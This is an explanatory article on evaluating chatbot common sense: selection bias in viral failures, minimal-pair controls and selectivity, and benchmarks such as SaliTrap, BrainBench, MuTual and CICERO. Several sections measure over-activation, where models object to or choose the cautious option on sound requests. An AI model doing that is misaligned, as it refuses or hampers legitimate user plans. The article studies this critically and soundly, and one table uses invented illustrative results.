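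Correct answers are also harder to interpret now that the question is famous. Claude Fable 5 called it "a classic trick question". Marina Danilevsky, another scientist at IBM, said that the example no longer works as a test because it is on Reddit and "it's been learned". A similar but less familiar question is a better test. When Li and colleagues asked ten models whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the models said drive only 46% of the time on average. The ten included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but none of the four models in the July poll, and those four may do better.

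The software developer Simon Willison informally tests models by asking them to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and people have often wondered whether AI companies train their models to do well on this test. Willison (2026) describes how Dylan Castillo investigated this by combining eight animals with six vehicles and running each of the 48 prompts three times on seven models. If a company had trained its model only on the pelican prompt, the model should draw that combination better than the others, a difference that even a hundred drawings of the pelican alone couldn't show.

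### Choosing which conversations to publish

Suppose a system has a 5% chance of failing each probe, and a tester publishes only the failures. If the tester tries 40 probes, the chance that the system passes them all is 0.95^40, or about 13%, so the tester has about an 87% chance of finding at least one failure to publish.

A much worse system, which fails half of its probes, would almost certainly produce a failure too, so the likelihood ratio of the published failure is only 1 ÷ 0.87, or about 1.15. If the tester had announced a single probe beforehand and reported the result either way, the ratio for a failure would have been 0.5 ÷ 0.05, or 10.

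Readers can recover most of the lost information if the tester reports the number of probes. Two failures in 40 give a Wilson interval of about 1% to 17%, which rules out the worse system. The count has to include attempts the tester abandoned because the model was answering well.

This kind of selection can happen even when everyone is honest. If 1,000 people each ask one question of a system that fails 1% of the time, about ten will see a failure, and those ten are the most likely to post a screenshot. The car-wash question spread because chatbots got it wrong. No one would have shared a question about whether to take an umbrella in the rain if every chatbot had said yes. The car-wash question is therefore a biased sample of everyday questions, however carefully Opper ran the test.

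Researchers sometimes select failures on purpose. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of questions with similar traps by testing each draft on a strong model. They rewrote the drafts it answered correctly too easily and kept natural-sounding ones that it failed. The best of the 12 models they tested avoided the trap in only 54.8% of the 1,145 items. Wu and colleagues say that they designed the benchmark to expose weaknesses, and that it doesn't estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use. Quoting the 54.8% as a measure of everyday common sense is the same mistake as generalising from a screenshot.

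### The case for informal tests

One failure refutes a claim that a system never fails. If a company says its assistant always checks whether a plan is possible, a single genuine transcript in which it sends someone to a car wash without a car shows the company is wrong. The number of other questions the tester tried first doesn't matter, because the claim covered all of them.

A single success is weak evidence that a model can do something, especially when there are only two possible answers. Sonar's one correct answer was to drive the 50 metres rather than walk, but it argued that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than driving. It didn't notice that the car needed to be there. A tester who wants to use a success as evidence should at least read the model's reasoning.

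Informal tests also take little work. Kévin needed four short chats, and Wunderlich's repeat runs took 530 short API calls. But Li and colleagues needed 22 trained annotators to check the questions for their benchmark of 100 scenarios. That much work makes little sense without some reason to suspect a weakness, and a few odd conversations can provide that reason.

The most important argument for informal testing is that it finds mistakes that benchmark makers haven't thought to look for. Thousands of people bring their own errands and jokes to a chatbot, and a question someone has just made up can't be in the model's training data. Kévin's single question about the car wash did point to a real weakness. Li and colleagues tested 14 models on a broader set of questions with hidden requirements, and the overall score alone would have hidden this weakness. The models averaged 84% overall but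 only 61.5% on questions where, as with the car wash, some object has to be at the destination.

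## Writing probes that have a control

Even a correct answer to one of those questions is hard to interpret. A model may answer "drive" because it has inferred that the car must be at the car wash, or because it tends to choose the more cautious option, the one that takes more effort but is less likely to fail. Li and colleagues point out that someone who asks only about washing the car can't tell which happened.

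One way to find out is to ask the model whether to walk or drive to the same car wash to buy a gift card. A model that answered "drive" because the car had to be there will now answer "walk", while a model that defaults to the cautious answer will still answer "drive". Researchers call the two questions a minimal pair, which means two test items that differ in one fact, chosen so that the right answer changes.

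### Measuring selectivity

Li and colleagues call the question with the hidden requirement the Active version and the question without it the Removed version. If pA is how often a model picks the cautious option in the Active version, and pR is how often it does so in the Removed version, then its selectivity is

S = pA − pR

A model that always takes the requirement into account scores 1. A model that ignores it scores 0, whether it always says "drive", always says "walk" or picks at random. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on the two versions, puts the same information on a more familiar scale:

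balanced accuracy = (1 + S) ÷ 2

A model that always says "drive" gets 100% on a test made up only of Active questions, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

Picking the cautious option when nothing requires it is over-activation, and its rate is pR. Missing a requirement that does apply is under-activation, and its rate is 1 − pA. A one-sided test, which asks only the Active questions, overstates balanced accuracy by

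(over-activation − under-activation) ÷ 2

Li and colleagues measured these rates with CORE-100, a set of 100 minimal pairs. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" changes whether a person could carry the object. Each model answered each version seven times. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious option in every Active trial and in 18.4% of Removed trials, so its selectivity is 1.000 − 0.184 = 0.816 and its balanced accuracy is 0.908. The one-sided test overstates its balanced accuracy by about 9 points. GPT-5.4 chose the cautious option in 91.6% of Active trials and 30.6% of Removed trials, so its selectivity is 0.610 and its balanced accuracy is 0.805, which the one-sided test overstates by about 11 points.

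| | Cautious option, Active | Cautious option, Removed | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.876 | 0.938 | 0.055 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.867 | 0.933 | 0.032 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 0.816 | 0.908 | 0.092 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.610 | 0.805 | 0.111 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.410 | 0.705 | 0.099 |

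The one-sided test puts Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 only 8 points apart, but their selectivity differs by 21 points.

Selectivity gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, but users may consider one worse than the other. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, while walking to a car wash to wash the car wastes the whole trip. A person choosing an assistant might therefore care more about pA than about S. But both versions matter equally for testing whether the requirement affects the model's answer. A tester should report both rates along with S so that readers can weigh the mistakes for themselves.

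### Moving the car wash further away

Li and colleagues also tested the car-wash question on seven open models, which anyone can download and run, so they could measure the probabilities each model gave to "walk" and "drive". They placed the car wash at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, then repeated the test with a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

A model that understood that the car had to be at the car wash would prefer driving at every distance. Six of the seven models didn't. Qwen3-32B, for example, preferred walking to a coffee shop 3 kilometres away and switched to driving at 5 kilometres. For the car wash, it still preferred walking at 1 kilometre and switched at 2. The need to wash the car shifted the model's preference towards driving, much as a longer distance would have. In all seven models, the preference for walking weakened similarly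 with distance for both destinations (the correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.97). Li and colleagues conclude that the hidden requirement influences the decision but doesn't determine it.

The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. But its preference for walking was weak in general, and it favoured driving even to a coffee shop 500 metres away. Li and colleagues attribute its correct answers to this weak preference. The model may instead have taken the requirement into account and favoured driving more strongly as the distance grew, since distance is a further reason to drive. Their tyre-shop version of the test can't settle this, because it counts "drive" as correct for a user with a flat tyre, although their own list of hidden requirements treats driving on a flat tyre as a mistake. CORE-100 gives better support for their explanation. On its 16 scenarios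 in which something has to be at the destination, GPT-OSS-120B chose the right option in only 48% of Active trials.

The models in the distance test had no chance to write out reasoning before answering, so the results describe only their immediate answers. A model that reasons before it replies could do better.

### From 500 prompts to 100 pairs

To find out how common such mistakes are, Li and colleagues wrote a stress test of 500 prompts called HOB (Heuristic Override Benchmark). This is the broader set on which 14 models did worst when an object had to be at the destination. Other prompts involve a sofa that is too heavy to carry home, a petrol station that doesn't repair tyres, or a shop that has closed. Nineteen scenarios came in three versions that differed in how tempting one detail was. In one scenario, the car wash was 50 metres away, a ten-minute walk away or two miles away. Average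 accuracy was 70.0% with the most tempting detail and 84.3% with the least tempting.

HOB also included 141 rewritten prompts without the hidden requirement, and 11 of the 14 models did worse on these than on the originals. The rewrites changed too much to show whether this reflects a cautious habit, as it appears to. For example, one rewrite replaced a user who wants a clean car for a road trip the next day with one who wants a gift card for a friend's birthday. The two versions of a prompt also differed in length by about ten words on average, and any of these changes could explain why a model answers them differently. Li and colleagues later set a standard for minimal pairs, and only 4 of the 100 HOB pairs they checked met it.

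They built CORE-100 to meet that standard, starting with 141 candidate scenarios. Five people judged each version of a scenario, and nobody saw both versions in the same round. Two others compared the versions side by side to check that only the intended fact had changed. A scenario qualified only if at least four of the five raters agreed on the right action in each version and that action differed between the two. In the final 100 pairs, the versions differ in length by a quarter of a word on average.

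Each scenario also has two versions with an added clause. In one, the clause states the requirement, such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry". In the other, it is irrelevant but similar in length, such as a clause about the couch's fabric cover. Comparing the two shows whether a model benefits from the information or just from having more text. Stating the requirement raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points more than the irrelevant clause did. Models that rarely missed the requirement gained much less.

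Li and colleagues preregistered their analysis plan in July 2026 and fixed the scenarios before any model answered them. They logged five changes to the plan. One lowered the minimum rating for how natural a scenario sounded from 4 to 3 out of 5, because no scenario that met the other criteria would have passed at 4. They based this change on the human ratings alone, so it is unlikely to have favoured a particular model, but the scenarios sound less natural than they had intended.

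All ten models over-activated more often than they under-activated, so the one-sided test overstated how well each of them did. Pairing also changed the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from first to fourth, DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second, and GPT-5.4 fell from seventh to ninth. The 95% intervals for selectivity are 0.74 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.78 to 0.90 for DeepSeek R1, so their order could easily be reversed. GPT-5.4's interval, 0.52 to 0.70, is entirely below both.

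The comparison with people is also uncertain. Li and colleagues report that nine of the ten models were less selective than the raters, but for three of them, including Claude Opus 4.6, the interval contains the raters' score of 0.867. The raters also had an advantage because their own answers determined which scenarios were kept. If keeping a scenario required at least 80% of raters to choose the cautious option in the Active version and at most 20% to choose it in the Removed version, their selectivity could not have been below 0.6. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the human figure is optimistic, and a new group of people would probably score lower.

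They also write that frontier models "have not solved the car-wash problem". This is true of some of the models they tested. When an object had to be at the destination, GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 47% of Active trials, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time. The remaining fault in these two models was mostly over-activation. Claude Opus 4.6 usually chose the cautious option in both versions of 19 scenarios, and did not usually miss the requirement in any scenario.

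### Fixes that only make a model more cautious

A tester who looks only at Active questions can also miss the harm done by an attempted fix. Li and colleagues told DeepSeek R1 to imagine, before answering, that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. The model's accuracy on the Active questions barely changed. But the rate at which it chose the cautious option on the Removed questions rose by 31 points, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

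Milder instructions had little effect. Li and colleagues tried three on four models, telling each model to think step by step, list the conditions the goal depends on, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations gave an improvement that was still statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests, and it raised selectivity by just 0.04.

Combining both kinds of question into one score can also hide a problem. On HOB, telling Llama 4 Scout to list the necessary conditions raised the share of all prompts it got right in all ten attempts from 51.2% to 57.8%. But on the prompts with a hidden requirement, which the instruction was meant to help with, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

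### Counting objections to nonsense

The same ambiguity affects tests of whether chatbots object to nonsense. Arena, a site that ranks AI models, describes one called BullshitBench, a set of 100 meaningless questions that use real technical terms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, and GPT-5.4 clearly rejected 48%. The description doesn't mention any sensible questions for comparison, so we can't tell from these scores whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 is much better at spotting nonsense or objects more often to questions in general.

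A model that habitually objects can score well on a test that contains only false assumptions. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, studied methods for catching false assumptions in users' questions. The methods that caught more of them usually rejected more true assumptions too. On assumptions from questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash, relying on its own knowledge, rejected 93 of 100 false assumptions but also 78 of 116 true ones. It would score 93% on the false assumptions alone, but its selectivity is only 0.93 − 0.67, or 0.26.

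In other cases a control shows that the objections were genuine. *RPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice faulty premises in requests for recommendations, includes 400 pairs of faulty and sound requests. Overall, 11 models objected to 49.45% of the faulty requests and only 0.55% of the sound ones, so their selectivity of 0.49 is almost the same as their detection rate. The models missed about half of the faulty premises, but nearly all their objections were justified.

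### SaliTrap and the problem with choosing hard items

The SaliTrap benchmark, which Wu and colleagues built from questions that strong models had failed, has no feasible tasks as controls. In each item, a user asks for help with an impossible plan and gives, on average, six numbers that can prompt the model to start calculating. In one, a user wants to move 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel and asks how many trips it will take. In another, a user plans to pay at a supermarket with amusement park tokens and asks how much change to expect.

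To pass, a model has to point out the problem and not plan as if it didn't exist. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, at 54.8%, and MiniMax-M2.7 did worst, at 8.8%. In many failures, the model noticed the problem but went along with the plan anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44.0% of the items and raised no objection at all on 28.6%.

Wu and colleagues then retested four of the models on the cases in which a model had noticed the problem but gone along with it. Sometimes they warned that the task might be impossible, and sometimes they said outright that it was a trap. They also tried asking only about the fact behind the task, such as whether an open funnel can hold sand. Asked only about the fact, the models gave a passing answer in 90% to 97% of these cases. With the warning, three of the models did about as well (90% to 99%), but Claude Opus 4.6 passed in only 60%.

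Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the relevant common sense and that the misleading task suppresses it. This is plausible for the cases they tested, but in those cases the model had already shown that it knew something was wrong. For Claude Opus 4.6, there were about 150 such items. The model had raised no objection on roughly 470 others, where it might lack the knowledge.

The follow-up questions also needed controls. The right response was always that the plan couldn't work, so a model that called every plan impossible would have got full marks. Asking the same question about a bucket would have shown whether the model's answer depended on the funnel. Wu and colleagues propose telling the model to check first whether the tools and conditions suit the task, which raised GLM-5.1's pass rate from 25.9% to 57.4%. Without feasible tasks as controls, we can't tell whether the model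 also began to reject plans that would have worked.

SaliTrap's scores can't show how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept only questions that models had failed. An assistant might miss the problem in 20 of 100 impossible plans or in 20 of 10,000, and keeping only those 20 could produce the same benchmark either way. Rewriting the easy items to hide the problem better also made them less like what people normally ask.

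An everyday rate also depends on how often people ask questions that contain a false assumption. Wang and colleagues classified 100 questions from real conversations with chatbots and found that about 13 did. When they weighted their results by that proportion, answering the question directly performed better overall than any of the methods for catching false assumptions.

Choosing items this way can also make comparisons between models unfair. Wu and colleagues used the failures of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to decide which items to keep, and then included all four in the final test. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) analyses benchmarks that keep the questions that few models in a panel can solve. It proves that letting a model's answers help decide which questions to keep can never raise that model's score, as long as the same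 answers are used to score it. In simulations with a coding benchmark, being one of eight models on the panel lowered a model's score by about 4 points.

SaliTrap's final scores came from fresh answers, so the proof doesn't strictly apply. But Wu and colleagues kept an item only if the failure recurred in most of five repeat trials, which makes the same model likely to fail again. Related models may also score lower. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that a test set can be unfairly hard for a model built on the same base as the one that filtered it. Claude Opus 4.7 came first despite any such handicap, but the gaps between the four selecting models and the other eight are hard to interpret.

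### Valid and corrupted explanations

Researchers were using pairs to test common sense in dialogue models before today's chatbots existed. *Probing Commonsense Explanation in Dialogue Response Generation* (Zhou, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a model could tell a valid explanation of a reply from a corrupted one. In the main example, someone who has been trying to sell a house says "I'm so happy". A valid explanation is that finding a buyer caused the happiness. One corrupted version swaps cause and effect, another says that finding a buyer does not cause happiness, and a third gives an irrelevant reason, such as being in a house. Other corrupted versions are nonsense, made by shuffling, deleting or reversing the words.

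To get the valid explanations, they had a language model write about 6,000 candidates for 1,200 dialogues. They kept the 26% that all three annotators judged relevant, plausible and more than a repetition of an earlier line. One probe measured whether the model being tested gave the reply a higher probability after the valid explanation than after the corrupted one. The other added "why?" after the reply and measured which explanation the model gave a higher probability. Guessing would be right half the time on both probes.

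When the corrupted explanation was grammatical but illogical, models such as DialoGPT, BART and the original BlenderBot were right between 39% and 64% of the time, depending on the model, the probe and the source of the dialogues. People who did the same tasks on a sample were right 90% to 100% of the time.

The nonsense versions make these scores easier to interpret. When BlenderBot had to choose between explanations, it preferred the valid one over nonsense 83% to 87% of the time, but over an illogical one only about 60% of the time, so it was much better at recognising bad English than bad reasoning. In the probe that measured the probability of the reply, BlenderBot did no better than chance even when the alternative was nonsense. The explanation seems to have had little useful effect on the reply, so we can learn little from that probe about BlenderBot's common sense.

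The models are long out of date, but the study also shows how the wording of a pair can distort a result. DialoGPT and BART preferred the explanation with "does not cause" about 70% of the time, which looks more like a bias towards the phrase than random guessing. Training could create the opposite bias, because none of the valid explanations contained a negated link. A model trained on them could learn to reject "does not cause" regardless of meaning.

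Related words can mislead a model as well. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared impossible sentences with possible but unlikely ones. In one pair, either a brake or an explorer gives a car a parking ticket. Only the explorer could do this, but "brake" is more closely related to "car". When the impossible sentence had the more closely related word, none of the models tested did better than chance. These were base models, which aren't trained as chat assistants, and the test used sentence probabilities instead of replies. Still, a tester should make sure that the absurd statements don't all contain the less closely related word, because a model could then get them right from word relatedness alone.

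### A worked design

For testing whether a chatbot notices absurd statements, a statement that is unusual but possible is a better control than an ordinary one. With an ordinary control, a chatbot that questions anything unusual would object to a fish eating a cat and accept a cat eating a fish. It would get full marks without distinguishing the impossible from the unusual. People can make this distinction intuitively, according to *Shades of Zero* (2025), a study of how people and language models treat improbable and impossible events.

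| Absurd | Unusual but possible |
|---|---|
| My goldfish ate the neighbour's cat. | My python ate the neighbour's cat. |
| My sister ran 1,000 miles yesterday. | My sister ran 100 miles yesterday. |
| I met my wife last year and we've been married for five years. | I met my wife last year and we've been married for five months. |
| My dog asked me for a biscuit in English this morning. | My parrot asked me for a biscuit in English this morning. |

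The tester writes about 150 pairs and asks five people per statement whether they would question it if a friend said it seriously. Nobody sees both halves of a pair. The tester keeps a pair only if at least four people would question the absurd statement and at most one would question the other. Before running any model, the tester decides what counts as an objection. "Do you mean 10 miles?" counts, but "Wow, 100 miles!" doesn't. The tester then enters each statement in a fresh chat, after a line saying that the user is describing real events.

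Suppose 100 pairs remain and two models give these invented results.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Objects only to the absurd statement | 46 pairs | 68 pairs |
| Objects to both | 44 pairs | 7 pairs |
| Objects to neither | 9 pairs | 24 pairs |
| Objects only to the possible statement | 1 pair | 1 pair |
| Objections to absurd statements | 90% | 75% |
| Objections to possible statements | 45% | 8% |
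| Selectivity | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.725 | 0.835 |

Model A objects to 90% of the absurd statements and Model B to 75%, so Model A would win a one-sided test by 15 points. But Model A also objects to 45% of the statements that could be true, compared with 8% for Model B, so its selectivity is lower. An objection from Model A has a likelihood ratio of 2 (90 ÷ 45) in favour of the statement being absurd, compared with about 9 (75 ÷ 8) for Model B.

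The difference in selectivity is 0.22, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.14 if the two models' results are independent. With only 25 pairs, the margin would be about 0.28, and the tester couldn't say which model was more selective.

A control exposes a habit only if the habit leads to a wrong answer on that control, so ordinary controls could have reversed the result. If the control in each pair had been something like "My sister ran five miles yesterday", Model A might have objected to 2% of the controls and Model B to 1%. Model A would then have had the higher selectivity, at 0.88 compared with 0.74 for Model B.

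A model can still score low for reasons other than missing knowledge, such as staying in character. When playing a tennis ball, LaMDA might have accepted both the talking dog and the talking parrot. Its selectivity on such pairs would then have been zero even if it had learned that dogs can't talk.

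## Choosing a benchmark for common sense in dialogue

Writing 150 pairs of statements and finding people to judge them is a lot of work, so a tester may prefer to use one of the many existing sets. Richardson and Heck sort these by the form of the answer, which can be yes or no, a word or a whole sentence. Sorting them by task is more useful for someone choosing a set. The model may have to answer a question that stands alone, answer a question about other people's conversation, or write a line of conversation itself. Few sets test the last of these, although it is what a chatbot does for its users.

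### Questions that stand alone

Four well-known sets consist of separate multiple-choice questions.

| Set | What it targets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | Which of two things a sentence is about | The piano didn't fit through the door because the ___ was too wide. (Piano or door?) |
| HellaSwag | What usually happens next | A woman cracks two eggs into a bowl. Which of these four sentences comes next? |
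| Social IQA | Motives, feelings and reactions | Alex spilled food all over the floor. What will Alex want to do next? |
| Physical IQA (PIQA) | How to do things with ordinary objects | Which is a better way to cut a piece of glass? |

The WinoGrande and HellaSwag examples are invented, and so is the question about what Alex will do next. The sentence about Alex began as an entry in ATOMIC, a database of the causes and effects of 24,000 short events. Zhou and colleagues explain that crowd workers turned "PersonX spills all over the floor" into a sentence about a named person. Social IQA has about 38,000 questions based on such sentences, each with three possible answers. HellaSwag's makers used adversarial filtering, replacing wrong answers that a model can easily rule out with ones that are harder for it to rule out.

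*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) uses the question about glass to illustrate Physical IQA. Tang writes that leading models now score close to people on most benchmarks of this kind, citing OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. These benchmarks therefore do little to distinguish leading models from one another. Their questions have also been public for years, so a high score may partly reflect contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data. A low score would still be informative, for example about a small model that runs on a phone.

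### BrainBench

Tang built BrainBench from the kinds of question that models still got wrong. It has 100 questions in 20 categories, which he based partly on failures that others had reported, including Opper's car-wash results. In one question, a boat needs repairs and the repair dock is 100 metres along the shore. Should the owner walk or sail? The answer is to sail, because the boat has to be at the dock. The model replies in its own words, and another language model compares the reply with the answer key.

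Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored highest of the eight models, at 80.3%, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini tied for lowest, at 39.7%. All eight models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better. Like SaliTrap's scores, these aren't everyday success rates, because Tang chose the categories for their difficulty.

Tang also reports consistency, the share of questions that a model got right every time he asked. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly 74.3% of the time but was right every time on only 58% of the questions. It is unclear how many times he asked each question, because the paper describes ten runs but gives totals out of 300 answers for 100 questions, which makes three. The number matters because getting a question right ten times in a row is much harder than getting it right three times.

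The results for individual categories are much weaker evidence than the overall scores, because each category has only five questions. Tang found that extended thinking lowered GPT-5.4's score on "naive physics" questions by 26.7 points, and he suggests that models can reason from a correct answer to a wrong one. If there were three runs, that drop is four answers out of 15. Even the overall score of 80.3% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, if the questions are treated as a sample of similar ones.

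Tang calls the questions trivially easy for people but acknowledges that he has no formal human baseline. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the three questions that no model ever got right reveal a weakness that all the models share or have disputable answers. In one published example, the user's internet connection is down and they ask whether to google the troubleshooting steps or call their internet provider. The answer key marks calling as correct, but plenty of people would look up the steps on their phone using mobile data.

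### Questions about a given dialogue

Other sets show the model a conversation between two people and test whether it understands it. *DREAM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2019) contains 10,197 questions about 6,444 dialogues, taken from English exams for Chinese learners. Each question has three possible answers from the original exam. In one dialogue, a boy won't clean his shoes because they will only get dirty again tomorrow. When he asks for food, his mother says he would only be hungry again tomorrow. The question is why she said she wouldn't feed him, and the right answer is that she wants to correct his bad habit. One wrong answer is that he had lunch at school, which she does mention.

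Sun and colleagues estimated from a sample that about 34% of the questions in DREAM need common sense. A model that guessed at these and answered all the others correctly would still score about 77%. A tester using DREAM to measure common sense should therefore score the questions that need it separately.

*MuTual* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2020) is also based on English exams, but in its 8,860 items the model chooses what a speaker says next. In one item, a man returns a phone to a woman who has just had a lovely family dinner at his restaurant. In the right reply, he thanks her for the compliment. In one wrong reply, he apologises that she didn't enjoy herself, and in the other two he treats her as his brother or his wife.

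To make these replies, annotators cut the conversation off once it contained the clue to the exam question, then turned the exam's right answer into the right reply and its two wrong answers into wrong replies. They wrote another wrong reply based on the right answer, such as the apology, which fits the speakers' relationship but not the woman's mood. All the wrong replies make sense on their own, and Cui and colleagues encouraged annotators to copy phrases from the conversation into them so that a model couldn't find the right reply by looking for repeated words.

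MuTual-plus, a harder version of MuTual, replaces one of the four replies with a line such as "Could you repeat that?" If that line replaces the right reply, it becomes the right answer. The conversations themselves make sense, so the model only has to see that the other three replies are worse. It doesn't have to notice anything wrong with what a speaker said, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model asks for clarification when it should.

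### Filling in a time

*TIMEDIAL* (Qin, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) tests common sense about time by blanking out a time expression in a dialogue. Each of its 1,104 items has two right options and two wrong ones for the blank, and a model has to rank both right options above both wrong ones. In one item, someone says how long their walk to the office takes. The right options are 15 and 20 minutes, and the wrong ones are 10 seconds and 20 hours.

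The linguists who wrote the wrong options followed rules designed to catch models that only match words. They first looked for another time phrase in the dialogue that would be wrong in the blank. If none worked, they used a number from the dialogue, and they made up an option only if that failed too. One model based on BERT, an early language model from Google, accepted 52% of the copied phrases.

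Some items test facts that people look up. In one, a waiter checks the ID of a customer ordering wine, and both 18 and 21 count as correct answers for the minimum age. But Qin and colleagues put only 5% of a 100-item sample in this "world knowledge" category and 60% under general common sense.

TimeDial could not have caught BlenderBot 3's mistake about the concert. Qin and colleagues blanked out only time expressions containing a number, so they never blanked out "tomorrow". They left the other expressions in place because they had found that models could often predict them.

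### Explaining what someone said

Two related datasets test whether a model can explain a line of dialogue. CIDER (2021) links parts of a dialogue, for example by marking "missed the bus" as the cause of "late". It covers only inferences that a reader can find in the dialogue itself. Its successor, CICERO, also includes speculative ones. It contains 53,105 inferences from 5,672 dialogues about causes, subsequent events, prerequisites, motives and emotional reactions.

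CICERO's multiple-choice questions have five options. In one question, a customer asks a shopkeeper for five California oranges, and the model has to choose what happens next. Answering correctly requires knowing that shopkeepers pack what people buy.

To make the wrong answers, Ghosal and colleagues trained the language model T5 to write sentences that contradicted the right answer. They then ran 14 rounds of adversarial filtering with another model, RoBERTa, and had people check the remaining options. Some of the supposedly wrong answers were plausible, so about 14% of the questions have more than one right answer.

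This method makes the scores hard to interpret. On questions with a single right answer, RoBERTa scored 83.3% and T5 scored 95.5%. Ghosal and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa did worse than a similar model, ELECTRA, because RoBERTa had helped select the wrong answers. They think T5 did well because it received all the options at once. T5 may also have recognised the style of the wrong answers, since a T5 model had written them.

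Shen, Ghosal and colleagues (2022), in *Multiview Contextual Commonsense Inference*, had people write the answers for a second version, CICEROv2. Each of its 8,351 questions has at least two right answers and two wrong ones, and the model has to find all the right ones. This suits common sense better than a single right answer, because a remark often has several plausible explanations. The second version also fixed a problem in the first, where the filtering had favoured wrong answers whose wording closely copied the right one.

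In one CICEROv2 dialogue, someone making chocolate banana cookies had planned to use oranges but thinks the bananas will taste better. One right answer about the cause is that the smell of orange doesn't go well with chocolate, and one wrong answer is that the speaker loves the taste of orange. But the answers people write can be odd too. The answer key also lists throwing the leftover oranges in the bin as a plausible next event, when most people would surely keep them.

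| Set | What the model has to do | Who made the wrong answers | Score from guessing | Best model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM (2019) | Answer a question, three options | Exam writers | 33% | 59.5% |
| MuTual (2020) | Choose the next reply, four options | Annotators, partly from exam answers | 25% | 71.3% |
| TimeDial (2021) | Find two right times among four | Linguists | 17% | 74.8% |
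| CICERO (2022), one right answer | Choose an explanation, five options | A language model, then a filter and human checkers | 20% | 95.7% |
| CICEROv2 (2022) | Find all the right explanations | Annotators | 17% at most | About 74% |

People scored 98.6% on DREAM, 93.8% on MuTual and 97.8% on TimeDial. The models' scores are out of date. T5-large, one of the strongest models tested, has 770 million parameters, compared with 175 billion for the largest BlenderBot 3. Anyone planning to use one of these sets should first try a current model on a sample of it, because the set may be too easy to be useful.

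The sets also overlap. The dialogues in CIDER and CICERO come from DREAM, MuTual and DailyDialog, the last of which was collected from websites for people learning English. CICEROv2 reuses dialogues from CICERO, and TimeDial uses DailyDialog. Good scores on several of these sets are not independent evidence, because all the conversations come from material for teaching or testing English.

Such conversations are tidier than real ones. Sun and colleagues ran a proofreading program on equally long samples of DREAM and transcripts from the television comedy *Friends*, and found 11 spelling errors in DREAM and 146 in *Friends*. Messages that people type to a chatbot are probably messier still.

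### Taking the dialogue away

Anyone who uses these sets should also run them with the dialogues removed, to find out how much the scores depend on the conversation. When Cui and colleagues did this with MuTual, RoBERTa's score fell from about 70% to 43.7%. They took the drop as a sign of the set's quality, because it showed that the model needed the conversation. But guessing would score 25%, so the model got about two-fifths of its advantage over guessing from the replies alone. Something in the wording of the replies must therefore have pointed to some of the correct answers.

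Shuffling the lines had even less effect. It lowered the score of another version of RoBERTa by only 3.8%, although people would find a shuffled conversation confusing.

When Qin and colleagues gave their models only the line of dialogue that contained the blank, the best model still scored 66.7% on TimeDial, compared with about 75% when it had the whole dialogue. This isn't necessarily a flaw in a test of common sense, since a 20-hour walk to the office is implausible whatever else the speakers say. But it makes a high score on TimeDial poor evidence that a model can follow a conversation. The difference between the scores with and without the rest of the dialogue is a better measure of that.

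### Writing the next line

To build Commonsense-Dialogues, Zhou and colleagues gave crowd workers a situation from Social IQA, such as Tracy getting a raise from her employer, and asked each worker to write both sides of a four-to-six-turn conversation between Tracy and a friend. The dataset doesn't include incorrect replies for a model to rule out, but a tester can give a model the first few lines of a conversation and have it write the next one.

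People then have to rate the replies. In 2021, human raters gave replies from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, an average of 6.9 out of 10 for common sense after it was trained on dialogues of this kind, and 4.8 after it was trained on other dialogues. Human replies scored 9.2.

The workers wrote 25,000 dialogues, but Zhou and colleagues released only about 11,000. They kept dialogues in which ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts, linked a word in one line to a word in the next, such as "doctor" to "specialist". Such links are a crude sign of common sense. Only about 44% of the new dialogues passed, compared with 53% to 73% in three existing collections, even though the workers had written the new ones specifically to show common sense. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses deeper connections. A tester interested in unstated inferences should choose situations by hand.

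### Repairing a bad line

Richardson, Sundar and Heck (2023) built *SYNDICOM*, a dataset of about 19,700 dialogues with deliberate errors. They linked entries from ATOMIC into chains, had GPT-3.5 turn each chain into a dialogue, and then had it reverse the meaning of the last line. Two crowd workers explained what was wrong with each reversed line. Researchers can use the dataset to train a model to explain an error or write a better reply.

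In one dialogue, a musician who wants to impress people says they always carry their violin. In the valid reply, the other speaker is glad the musician wants to share their creativity. The reversed reply is "That's awful. I don't want to share my creativity."

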